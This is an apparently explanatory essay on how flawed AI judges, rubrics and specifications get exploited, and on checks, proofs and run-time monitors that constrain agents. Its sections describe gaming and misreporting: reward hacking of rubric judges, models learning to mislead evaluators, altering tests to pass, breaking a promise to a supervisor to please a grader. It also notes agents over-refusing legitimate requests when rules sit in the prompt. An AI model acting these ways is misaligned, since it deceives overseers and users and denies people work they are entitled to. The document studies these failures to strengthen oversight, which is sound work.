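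### Choosing the best of a hundred drafts

A judge's errors matter even without training. Suppose the agent writes 100 drafts of the refund page and the company publishes the one with the highest score. Each draft's true quality is scaled so that quality has mean 0 and variance 1. The judge's score is the true quality plus a normally distributed error that has mean 0 and is independent of quality.

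The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. If quality and the judge's error are independent and each has variance 1, the scores have variance 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41, so the winning score averages 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.5. Gao and colleagues prove that the expected share of such a score due to quality is the variance of quality divided by the variance of the score, which here is one half. The winner's expected quality is therefore about 1.8, and the judge overrates it by the same amount on average.

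If the error has variance 9, the scores have a standard deviation of 3.16 and the winning score averages 7.9, only a tenth of which comes from quality.

| Variance of the judge's error | Winner's average score | Expected quality | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 9 | 7.9 | 0.8 | 7.1 |

The third judge is the worst but gives the highest score. A company that saw only the scores would think it had done much better with that judge than with the first, when its page is less than a third as good. The expected quality of 0.8 is still better than the zero expected from picking a draft at random. Larger pools improve quality slowly. With 10,000 drafts, expected quality under the third judge rises to about 1.2, and expected error rises to about 11.

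If nine such judges made independent errors, averaging their scores would cut the error variance from 9 to 1 and more than double the expected quality. But nine copies of one model share most of their errors, and averaging does not reduce shared errors.

The example also assumes that very large errors are extremely rare, as they are in a normal distribution. A judge with heavy-tailed errors is usually about right but occasionally very wrong, for instance because some phrase triggers full marks. A draft that scores 15 may be an average draft that the judge overrated by 15, or a draft of quality 1.5 overrated by 13.5. Drafts of quality 1.5 are about a third as common as average ones. With normal errors of variance 9, an error of 13.5 is about eleven times as common as an error of 15, so the better draft is more than three times as likely as the average one. If the frequency of errors is instead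 inversely proportional to the cube of their size, the smaller error is only about 1.4 times as common, and the average draft is more than twice as likely as the better one.

This difference between the two errors matters less as scores rise. With such a judge, generating more drafts helps at first, but the expected quality of the winning draft eventually falls back to the average, because extra drafts mostly give the judge more chances to make a very large mistake.

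Errors can also depend on quality. Cutting the refund exceptions, for example, makes the page worse but raises its readability mark. If quality and error are jointly normal and the error variance is 9, a correlation of −1/3 between them makes the winning draft no better, on average, than one picked at random, and a more negative correlation makes it worse.

### Over-optimising a reward model

Training against a score is a more powerful form of selection, and it can continue past the point where it helps. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the regime where more proxy reward means strictly less true reward.

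In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how optimising a language model against an imitation of a judge affects the score the original judge gives it. Because human labels are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its score as the true, or "gold", score. They had this model label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it. They then optimised a language model against each of these proxies, by picking the best of n answers or by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score throughout.

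The gold score rose, peaked and fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues fitted the curves with a distance d, the square root of the KL divergence, which is a standard measure of how far the model's behaviour has moved from its starting point. For picking the best of n, the gold score is

R = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it is

R = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The first curve peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance all the gains are gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on up to 60,000, where it still held.

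Normally distributed errors can't produce this fall, because with them expected quality always rises with the score, as in the selection example. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on, which weakens the link between the proxy's score and the gold score.

Larger proxies and more labels both reduced the problem, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A penalty for moving away from the original model worked no better than stopping early. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation because it started better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. Gao and colleagues also calculated the benefit of retraining the proxy on fresh labels along the way. If α and β stay constant, dividing the same distance d into k rounds adds βd·log k to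 the final gold score.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that a similar formula fits methods that train the language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem in these methods and may have made it worse.

A model produced the gold score in the 2022 experiment. The experiment therefore measures the mismatch between the labels and the reward model, and leaves out any mismatch between the labels people give and what they want. Gao and colleagues call this omission their main limitation.

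### When the judge is a person

In 2024, Wen and colleagues tested whether training on a proxy for human approval makes a model better at fooling people. They used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model based on Llama 2 7B answered a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. They trained it against two different reward models, one fitted to human judgements of similar arguments and one fitted to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models. In the second, a model based on DeepSeek-Coder 7B wrote a program and was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests, a reward that imitated how their evaluators checked code.

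Researchers hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students with Python experience to evaluate a model's output from before and after training. Readers had three minutes for each answer and programmers had ten, and both earned more for correct verdicts. Training barely changed how often the output was correct, but the evaluators approved it more often.

| Task and training signal | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
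|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' output, so carelessness doesn't explain the change. On the questions, the trained models invented more convincing evidence and defended wrong answers more consistently. Their wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, correctness improved and the wrong outputs misled people far less often.

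In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the study's code and found major bugs that, in their view, made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected and reran one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. The study's figures are therefore a poor guide to ordinary training. At most, they show that a model trained on a badly flawed signal can also get its mistakes past attentive people. The underlying incentive doesn't depend on the original study, since any training on ratings will reinforce a plausible mistake that raters approve.

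### When rubric scores rise and quality does not

Rubrics became a common response to the weaknesses of ratings and bare marks. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 20,000 medical questions and about as many science questions. For each question, a stronger model read a reference answer and wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 items. For example, the rubric for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient requires the correct formula and a warning against correcting the problem too fast. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, was the judge.

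In the most successful version, the judge used the whole rubric to give one overall mark, instead of ticking off each criterion and adding up the ticks. Training on this mark raised scores by up to 31 per cent on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and by up to 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, compared with training on a mark from 1 to 10 given without a rubric. Using the same generic criteria for every question, such as "the response is concise", worked less well than writing a rubric for each question.

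The HealthBench gain is harder to interpret than the GPQA-Diamond gain because GPT-4o-mini scored the answers both in training and on HealthBench. The physicians' criteria were new to the trained model, but it had had thousands of chances to learn what this judge would accept. GPQA-Diamond's multiple-choice questions have right answers, so the smaller gain there is better evidence that the model improved.

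Two experiments from 2026 show how much a model can learn about this particular judge. Mahmoud and colleagues trained some of their models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge of which criteria each answer met, and compared its judgements with those of a panel of three stronger models. On the untrained model's answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83 per cent of criteria in medicine and 76 per cent in science. At regular points in the training, they took the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly marked as met and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three stronger models marked as unmet. That share rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science.

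They collected more than 53,000 such errors. Often a criterion required two things and the judge accepted an answer that contained only one. In other cases the judge inferred a claim that wasn't in the answer, or accepted something that was merely on the same broad topic. A much stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, made about a seventh as many errors, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions.

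In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini's scores as the reward. Every 20 steps, they tested the models on different questions and had the answers scored by both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs about twenty times as much. In medicine, Sonnet's score for the largest model peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising, to 72 per cent. In science, Sonnet's score fell 21.5 points from its peak.

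A gap between two judges' scores at one moment proves little, because one judge may just be stricter. But a constant difference in strictness would keep the curves parallel, so it can't explain why one turns down while the other goes up. Yang and colleagues admit that the stronger judge's errors might also change as the answers change, so they also examined the answers, which had become more uniform and template-like.

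A real judge has many biases, so experiments of this kind have trouble separating one from another. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore plant known biases in a model judge. Because they know the biases, they can identify when a model begins to exploit them. They use this to test an agent that searches training logs for the same moment.

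### What reduced the problem

A better judge helped most against false ticks. When Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B as the judge in training, the share of new ticks that the panel rejected stayed between 15 and 28 per cent and did not climb. Overall quality, judged without the rubric on a seven-point scale, fell by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science.

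The remaining loss seems to come from the rubrics. Even with the strong judge, panel members who did not see the rubric preferred the original model's answer on 78.4 per cent of medical questions. About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9 per cent to being correct or leaving something out. The facts that belong in an answer are much easier to list than every way it could be misleading or bloated. Gunjal and colleagues had already tried adding criteria for common mistakes, which made no difference to their results. They suggest that models are bad at guessing which mistakes will matter.

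Yang and colleagues kept the rubric unchanged but randomly ignored 30 to 50 per cent of its criteria at each training step, so that no single trick would always raise the score. In science, the stronger judge gave the largest model an average score late in training of up to 57.4 per cent with this method, compared with 50.4 per cent without it. Scores still fell, but more slowly, and they peaked at about the same level as in ordinary training. The ordinary science run peaked at 67.5 per cent, so stopping it there would have given a higher score than any of the randomised runs had at the end.

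Random omission is also less effective when several criteria reward the same thing. If three criteria all reward a tidy layout and each has a 50 per cent chance of being left out, all three are left out together only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues got a further improvement by grouping similar criteria and keeping or omitting each group as a whole.

To stop training at the peak, developers need a way to recognise it. They can't use the training judge's score, because it is still rising at that point. Periodic checks by a stronger judge work but cost more. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside judge. They have the model answer with the rubric in view, then measure how much less likely it would have been to write the same answer without the rubric. Over a successful run this gap shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. With the weak judge,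 the gap stopped shrinking in the middle of training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

*RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faulty rubrics before training starts. It can be combined with any of these methods, since they all act later.

### The case for using judges anyway

Supporters of judges and rubrics can reply that a flawed training signal is better than none, which is often the alternative. Much of the evidence supports them. In the selection example, a judge whose errors have nine times the variance of true quality still picks a better draft than chance would. Both Gao's and Yang's experiments show a real improvement at first, with problems arising when optimization continues too long.

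Good model judges are also roughly as reliable as people on individual criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the three models on their panel agreed with human experts in medicine and science about as well as the experts agreed with one another. Rubrics improve judges further. Gunjal and colleagues asked judges of different sizes to score answers that medical practitioners had approved and deliberately worse versions of the same answers. With a rubric, every judge was better at identifying the approved answer, and the smallest judges improved the most.

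On HealthBench, which Mahmoud and colleagues used as an outside check, the medical model trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended, while the one trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and later lost a quarter of its gain. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that combining rubrics for open questions with mechanical checks for closed ones works better than using either alone.

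The HealthBench result and the preference for the original model's answers conflict, and it is not obvious which to believe. HealthBench also grades with a rubric, so it may reward the same padding. The judges that worked without a rubric were models, which Mahmoud and colleagues had compared with human experts only on individual criteria, not on which answer was better overall. A blind comparison by doctors would help settle the question.

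The reply is strongest when the principal optimises only lightly. If errors are normally distributed, choosing the best of 10 drafts gives about 60 per cent of the gain from choosing the best of 100, with a tenth as many chances for the judge to make a rare, extreme mistake. The company could let a model choose among ten refund pages and ask a person to read the winner. Training an agent for hundreds of steps against the same model is much riskier, unless a different judge checks the results along the way.

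### Agents that follow the grader

The models in these experiments may simply have picked up habits that their judges happened to reward. More worryingly, training may teach a model to work out what the grader rewards and do that, whatever its developers or users want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves the same as a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

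Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, distinguish reward-seeking from serving users by training a model on false information about its grader. They write thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that describe what the grader rewards. One copy of the model learns that the grader rewards one style of code while users prefer another. A second copy learns the reverse. If each copy writes in the style its grader rewards, the difference between their code measures reward-seeking.

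The grader's preference must conflict with someone else's. In early trials that specified only one preference, models often inferred that everyone else shared it, so a model that followed the grader could have been trying to please the user. The documents also never describe how an AI behaves, because the model might just copy the description.

They applied the method to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capability and included no safety training. On neutral matters of coding style, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. Their choices in conflicts between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed little, so they had not just become more responsive to authority in general.

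Højmark and colleagues then gave the model a moral choice. It had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it. A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time after reading documents that said the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. When the documents said the grader rewards honesty and leadership wants the task finished, it broke the promise 9 per cent of the time. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The late version's rate before reading any documents was close to 87 per cent, so the large change came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. Even the good behaviour therefore depended on what the model thought would score well.

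Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had taught two models to pass coding tasks by altering the tests. The one based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, against 33 for the unmodified model. The one based on Kimi K2.5 shifted by 15 points, against 2. A shorter account by the same team, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), stresses that cheating does not imply reward-seeking, or the reverse. A model can skip difficult tests out of habit without representing a grader, and a reward-seeking model may never cheat if its grader is good.

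The trend over training comes from a single run of one model family, and mostly from short programming tasks. The graders in the documents score code, so nobody has yet shown the same effect for a judge of tone or clarity. The false documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways, although that would not easily explain why the effect grew during training and appeared only when the grader was involved.

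If the finding extends to subjective work, a principal can't correct a bad score just by stating what it wants. The company might tell its agent that accuracy matters more than readability, but an agent that believes a readability judge will decide the outcome could understand the instruction and still cut the refund exceptions.

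## Writing a task as terms that can be checked

Telling an agent that accuracy matters more than readability has little effect if nobody checks accuracy. A specification replaces such an instruction with conditions that someone other than the agent can test. Programmers divide these conditions into preconditions, which must hold before the work starts; postconditions, which must hold when it ends; and invariants, which must hold throughout.

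For a program that sorts a list of numbers, the precondition is that the input is a list of numbers, and an invariant might be that the program never changes the original file. The postcondition has to require that the output is in ascending order and contains exactly the input numbers, each as many times as it appeared in the input. If it required only ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list would meet it, because an empty list has no items out of order. Also requiring the output to contain every number in the input would rule out the empty list, but the program could still turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3.

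A specification can also demand too much. "Each number is larger than the one before" rejects a correctly sorted list if any number appears twice. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI-written programs that come with proofs, calls a specification sound if every correct solution meets it, and complete if every solution that meets it is correct. "The output is in order" is sound but incomplete. The principal will soon hear about an unsound specification because it fails honest work, but the bad work that an incomplete one accepts may go unnoticed.

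In ordinary software, a contract of this kind binds both sides, since the caller guarantees the precondition and the component delivers the postcondition. *Bounded Loops* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents but assumes nothing about how the agent behaves, so the contract must be a postcondition judged by a checker the agent cannot tamper with. If the help-page agent can edit the link checker, a passing check doesn't show that every link works.

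### Splitting a task until each part has a check

Few tasks are as tidy as sorting. For the rest, the contract-first decomposition that Tomašev and colleagues propose runs roughly as follows:

1. Propose a way of splitting the task into parts.
2. For each part, ask whether an available check can establish that the agent did it.
3. If one can, attach the check to the part and stop splitting it.
4. If the part's result is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, split it again and return to step 2.
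5. Mark the parts that need human judgement and assign them to people.
6. Compare several such plans by likely success, cost and duration, choose one, and keep the others in case circumstances change.
7. Write the final terms, including each agent's role, its resource limits and how often it must report.

A manager normally splits a job by who can do each piece. Here the split also depends on which checks are available, so two pieces that one agent could easily do together may be separated because they need different tests. Tomašev and colleagues accept that for short, routine, low-stakes jobs, the negotiation and checking can take more effort than the work is worth. Such jobs can be done without the procedure.

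### The kinds of check

In the simplest check, the principal tests the result directly, for example by running a program against test cases. If the principal lacks the expertise or access to do this, a third party such as an auditor, a human expert or a specialised agent can review the work.

A cryptographic proof suits computations that the principal can't repeat or isn't allowed to see. The agent supplies a short piece of data showing that a particular program, run on a particular input, produced the stated output. The principal can check this quickly without seeing any confidential data.

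Tomašev and colleagues also describe a verification game in which several agents judge the result and those who give the majority answer share a reward. Each agent does best by giving the answer it expects from the others, and the hope is that this is the true one. For disputes over subjective work, they propose that a panel of people or AI agents adjudicate, backed by money held in escrow.

None of these checks can correct a bad specification. A cryptographic proof can show that the link checker ran on the new pages, but not that checking links was the right test. Instructions hidden in the work can manipulate a reviewer that is a language model, which Tomašev and colleagues list among the security threats. A majority vote is much less useful if the voters make the same mistakes.

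In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 missions in which one agent handed work to another and fixed rules scored both. When the agents were copies of the same model, both failed on 90.0 per cent of the missions where at least one did. Using a different model for the second agent weakened the association between their failures. Choosing that model from a different vendor made no significant further difference.

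Suppose two reviewers each miss 2 per cent of faulty pages. If their misses were independent, 0.04 per cent of faulty pages would get past both. If their misses overlapped as much as the failures in that experiment, about 1.9 per cent would, and the second reviewer would catch almost none of the pages the first missed. The comparison is loose, because an agent may fail simply because it received bad work, whereas each reviewer would read the original page. The overlap is still a good reason to use a different model, or a person, for the second review.

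### The help pages as a list of terms

The company's original terms required that a program find no broken links and that a second model rate the pages as clear. The first term has the same flaw as "the output is in order", because a page with no links would pass. The table shows how the company might tighten its terms by asking what bad work would still pass.

| First version | Bad work that still passes | Tighter version | Check |
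|---|---|---|---|
| Every link works | Most links removed | Every link works, and each destination on the old page is still linked unless the company agreed to drop it | Program |
| The page covers the refund exceptions | "Some exceptions apply" | All forty exceptions in the refund policy appear with their correct conditions | Program to find them, policy expert to read them |
| A model rates the page clear | Smooth text with the difficult parts missing | At least nine of ten customers answer questions about refunds correctly after reading it | Reading test |
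| The old pages are gone | Deletion without a copy | Someone has restored the backup successfully before any deletion | Program |

The job also needs a precondition that the agent has the current refund policy and an invariant that customers can always reach either the old page or its replacement. Without the precondition, the agent might faithfully copy forty exceptions that the company abolished last year.

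The reading test lets the company measure much of what "clear" means, but ten customers are a small sample. If only 70 per cent of all customers would answer correctly, the page has about a 15 per cent chance of passing. Testing fifty customers with a pass mark of 45 cuts that chance to below one in a thousand, but costs five times as much. The company also has to hide the questions from the agent, or the agent may write a page that answers those questions and little else.

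Even a good reading test can't check everything that "clear" means. Two versions of the page may both pass, one faster-paced than the other, and somebody has to choose between them. The terms can name that person, perhaps the head of support, and set a deadline for their approval, so that an outsider can at least verify that they gave it.

### Where splitting breaks down

Splitting a matter of taste into terms that can be checked may never finish. The company might divide "friendly" into "uses everyday words", "addresses the reader as *you*" and "sounds warm". The first two can be checked, but "sounds warm" is about as hard to verify as "friendly", and splitting it again will probably leave a similar remainder. The company can complete its terms by having a person judge that remainder. If it drops the remainder because no check exists, it has defined friendliness as everyday words and the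 second person, and it can expect the agent to put its effort into those.

A task can also fail as a whole when each part passes its own checks. The refund page may call a customer's balance "store credit" while the account page calls it "wallet funds". Each page is accurate and every link works, so checks on single pages would miss that a customer who follows the link from one to the other can't tell that the two names mean the same thing.

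Small risks also add up. Suppose the job has ten parts, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of being faulty yet accepted. The chance that at least one faulty part is accepted is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. With fifty parts it is 64 per cent. To keep the overall risk near 2 per cent with ten parts, the company would have to reduce the risk for each part to about 0.2 per cent.

The 18 per cent figure assumes that the faults are independent, which the experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues gives reason to doubt. The chance of at least one fault would be only 2 per cent if all ten always occurred together, and 20 per cent if no two ever did. Shared blind spots make a second opinion less useful, but they also concentrate the faults in fewer ten-part jobs.

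Splitting may still be better than having one reader check the whole site. If that reader would miss a serious fault more than 18 per cent of the time, ten good narrow checks are safer. But the narrow checks have to cover what the reader would have looked for, including contradictions between pages.

*DelegateEval* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adopts decomposition and adds rules for these problems. It is a framework for judging platforms where individuals offer AI agents' services to clients. Before splitting a task, the evaluators write down what the agent must deliver, what evidence will count and how acceptance will work. They might divide "a reliable report" into a defined range of sources, calculations that others can reproduce, citations that support the conclusions, and a synthesis that answers the client's question. Programs check the calculations, and qualified reviewers assess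 the professional judgements. The evaluators then judge the complete report against the original request, so that passing a set of easy checks isn't enough.

If part of a task is still hard to assess after further splitting, Li and colleagues allow three responses: bring in a suitable expert, negotiate a narrower task before work begins, or leave acceptance pending. They rule out lowering the requirements during the test. They also require a delivery to meet every necessary condition, as well as reach the required total score, before it is accepted. Items that lack evidence stay in the test, so evaluators who can confirm only eight items out of ten may not report a perfect score on the eight.

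These rules would stop the company from quietly dropping "sounds warm" or accepting pages that contradict one another, but they wouldn't make the expert's opinion more reliable. The framework is also only a design, with no dataset, scoring protocol or trials, so nobody knows yet how often different reviewers would reach the same verdict using it.

### How often specifications are too weak

Formally verified software is a favourable test for checkable terms, because the check can cover every possible input instead of a sample. Languages such as Dafny, and tools such as Verus for Rust, let a programmer write preconditions and postconditions next to the code. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that for a loop in Dafny, the programmer supplies an invariant, and Dafny has to prove that the invariant holds when the loop starts, that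 each pass preserves it, and that it implies the postcondition when the loop ends. If the proof succeeds, the program meets its specification, and the remaining risk is that the specification allows the wrong behaviour.

AI models are much worse at writing specifications than at writing code. When Xie and colleagues tested ten models in spring 2026, the best, GPT-5.5, wrote correct code for 97.51 per cent of the problems on the first attempt but a correct specification for only 57.16 per cent. An earlier study, *Re:Form* (2025), examined 115 failures by models writing Dafny. In 60 of them the specification was weaker than the reference version, in 51 the verifier could not complete the proof, and in only 4 was the specification trivial. Most of the weak specifications therefore described part of the task, which makes them harder to spot than trivial ones.

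The share of programs that a verifier accepts doesn't measure correctness if the programs lack useful specifications. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduced an existing method in which a model solves Python problems by way of Dafny. On one set of problems, Dafny accepted 99.1 per cent of the programs, but 94.7 per cent of those accepted had no postcondition. Dafny had proved properties such as that these programs finish running, but not that they compute the right answer. The models weren't evading a requirement, because the example in their prompt had no postcondition either.

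Vempaty and colleagues recommend checking separately whether the verifier accepted the program, whether the postcondition refers to the specification, and whether the specification captures what the user wanted. A quick automatic check answers the second question, but only crudely. It rejects a sensible postcondition that the programmer wrote directly beside the code, and it accepts a reference to a condition that is always true. Every verified program in their own system passes this check, yet 11.48 per cent of them failed hidden tests on one Rust benchmark and 14.82 per cent on another. Weak specifications are a likely cause, although a failed test doesn't prove that the specification caused the failure.

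The most direct way to show that a specification is weak is to produce a different program that also meets it. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) automates this. It defines a specification as strong if it allows exactly one output for every permitted input, and weak if it allows more than one for some input. The tool first tries to prove strength by using Dafny to show, from the specification alone, that two runs on the same input must give the same output. If that fails, it makes small changes to the program, keeps the versions that still pass verification, and runs them on many inputs until one gives a different output.

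In one case, a program calculates how many rungs someone must add to a ladder so that no step is too long. The benchmark had labelled the specification strong, but the postcondition requires only that the answer be zero or more. The tool replaced the whole program with one that always returns 0, and Dafny accepted it. For a ladder whose only rung is at height 463, with a maximum step of 1, the original program returns 462 and the replacement returns 0.

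Among benchmark files containing a single program, 70.2 per cent of the specifications labelled strong were weak. The benchmark's creators had asked a model for one strong and one weak specification per problem, so this figure measures how often the "strong" label was wrong, not how often models write weak specifications. Human annotators did better on a second, smaller benchmark, where about a tenth of the specifications they had labelled strong were weak.

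Expert-built systems have the same problem. Silva and colleagues describe IronFleet, a verified distributed system whose specification did not require it to carry out each request exactly once. The original program did so anyway, but when other researchers removed the code that filters out duplicate requests, the system still passed verification.

Xie and colleagues looked for weak specifications in their own benchmark by turning postconditions into programs and running them on deliberately wrong answers. One problem asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 for both if the number is absent. Its postcondition accepted −9 and −8 because it did not require each position to be either −1 or at least zero. They found 60 incomplete postconditions in the benchmark of 1,006 problems, even though expert review had been part of building it.

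A company can use the same idea for work that isn't software. Before delegating the help pages, it could ask another agent to write the worst page that still meets every term, and then close the loopholes that the page reveals. It can't use Silva and colleagues' definition of weakness directly, because many different refund pages would be acceptable and a sensible specification has to allow them all. Instead, a bad page that passes is a sign that the terms are too weak, and somebody has to recognise that the page is bad.

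### What a proof checker guarantees

Writing the proofs used to be the harder part of verified programming. In the spring tests by Xie and colleagues, the best model proved only 13.82 per cent of the programs correct on its first attempt, even when given both the code and the specification. In October 2026, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues reported in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* that Claude Opus 5.5 had proved every program in the benchmark correct. Translating the programs and specifications into Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, produced 1,325 theorems. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20.

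The two results are not directly comparable, because the later agents used newer models and could revise their proofs up to 40 times. But Serbanuta and colleagues also gave the same model the benchmark's original proof task on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. It solved 49 of them, with up to ten attempts at each.

The agents had almost no room to cheat on the proofs, so a principal can rely on an accepted proof without trusting the model that wrote it. The agents could fill in a proof, but they could not change any character of the theorem or add assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Lean's kernel, the core program that checks proofs, verified every step, and each accepted proof had to pass again in a clean copy of the project.

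The guarantee covers only the theorem as written, because Lean doesn't check whether the theorem matches what the customer wants. For example, one of the theorems states that for every 32-bit whole number, a program returns the number with its digits reversed, or 0 if the reversed number is too large to store. If a customer had wanted an error message for such numbers, the proof would still be valid, but the program would be wrong for that customer.

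Serbanuta and colleagues therefore had to check separately that the 1,007 specifications still meant the same after translation. They ran the translations on the benchmark's correct and incorrect answers, which validated 658 of them. They checked 171 of the other 349 individually. The remaining 178 fell into two groups, and they reviewed a sample of 20 from each, so their confidence in the other 138 rests on those samples. They found no errors. An AI agent did much of this reviewing, and it compared each translation only with the benchmark's specification. The result relies on the experts who reviewed the benchmark to ensure that its specifications match what a user intended.

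The cost of a proof has fallen to about a dollar, but confirming what a specification means still takes judgement. Serbanuta and colleagues don't yet know how well their success will carry over to customers' software, where someone has to write the specification from scratch.

### Contracts enforced while the agent works

A proof is possible when the result is a program with exact terms. An agent that answers customers and issues refunds instead produces a series of actions, and the money may be gone before anyone inspects the result. For such work, a monitor can check each action before it takes effect.

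*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, a monitor that sits between an agent and its tools. Each contract has an assumption about the environment and a guarantee about the agent. For example, a contract might assume that the company's policy service supplies valid authorisations, and guarantee that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. If the policy service fails, the failure is recorded as a broken assumption rather than the agent's fault.

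ContrAgent turns each contract into a simple state machine that updates with every tool call. Suppose the contract requires approval before any refund and caps refunds at $42. If the agent has approval but tries to refund $50, the monitor blocks the call before it reaches the payment system and reports the violated rule to the agent, which can then try something else. The check doesn't use a language model, so the same sequence of actions always gets the same verdict.

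A duty to do something is harder to enforce than a ban. If the agent must send a confirmation after every refund, it hasn't broken the rule as long as it can still send one. ContrAgent reminds the agent of outstanding duties when the session is about to end, and records a failure if the agent still doesn't act.

Xiao and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated customer-service tasks in seven fields, including banking and healthcare. The company's procedures permitted some tasks and forbade others. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model.

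| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No procedures given | 91% | 32% |
| Procedures in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

Putting the procedures in the prompt prevented most violations, but it also made the agent refuse many legitimate requests, and refusals increased as rules were added. With a weaker model, the prompt blocked only 45 per cent of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98 per cent. The weaker agent completed fewer permitted tasks under ContrAgent, 68 per cent, because blocking bad actions doesn't make an agent better at finding good ones. ContrAgent grew out of software from Sponsio Labs, where two of the three researchers work. The benchmark also suits the method, because the benchmark's procedures were already explicit.

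The same contracts can grade finished work. On another customer-service benchmark, which checks only the final state of a database, Claude 3.7 completed 25 to 60 per cent of tasks on all four attempts, depending on the field. When Xiao and colleagues also required the agent to follow every procedural rule they had encoded, the figure fell to zero in all three fields. One rule, which forbids writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn, caused nearly all of that drop. Without it, the figures were 59, 26 and 19 per cent. A count of broken terms is therefore of little use until someone decides how much each term matters.

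Bhardwaj and colleagues build part of that decision into the contract. An agent breaches the contract if it breaks a hard condition even once, but it may break a soft condition if it recovers within a set number of steps. The company could make "no refund without approval" hard and "replies stay under 200 words" soft.

Run-time contracts can cover only what appears in the agent's actions. ContrAgent can detect that a refund exceeds $42, but not that a reply misled the customer about whether to expect one. Xiao and colleagues used a language model to draft the contracts' formulas and had people inspect them before use, so the meaning of each rule still depended on human review. When they replayed 5,435 recorded violations from their first benchmark, the contracts detected 75.1 per cent. Giving the monitor perfect information about whether the agent's main action had succeeded raised this only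 to 75.4 per cent. Xiao and colleagues attribute the remaining quarter to rules missing from the contracts.

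## Gaps in the written terms, and how agents treat them

A monitor can enforce only written rules. Xiao and colleagues' monitor missed about a quarter of the violations in their test, largely because rules were missing. More rules would have caught more violations, but nobody can write a rule for every situation. Economists and lawyers have long studied what happens in situations a contract doesn't cover.

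### Why contracts are incomplete

A complete, enforceable contract would specify the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. The agent would then always do best by doing what the principal wants. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, collect the reasons people rarely manage to write such a contract. They argue that designers of AI systems leave gaps in reward functions for much the same reasons.

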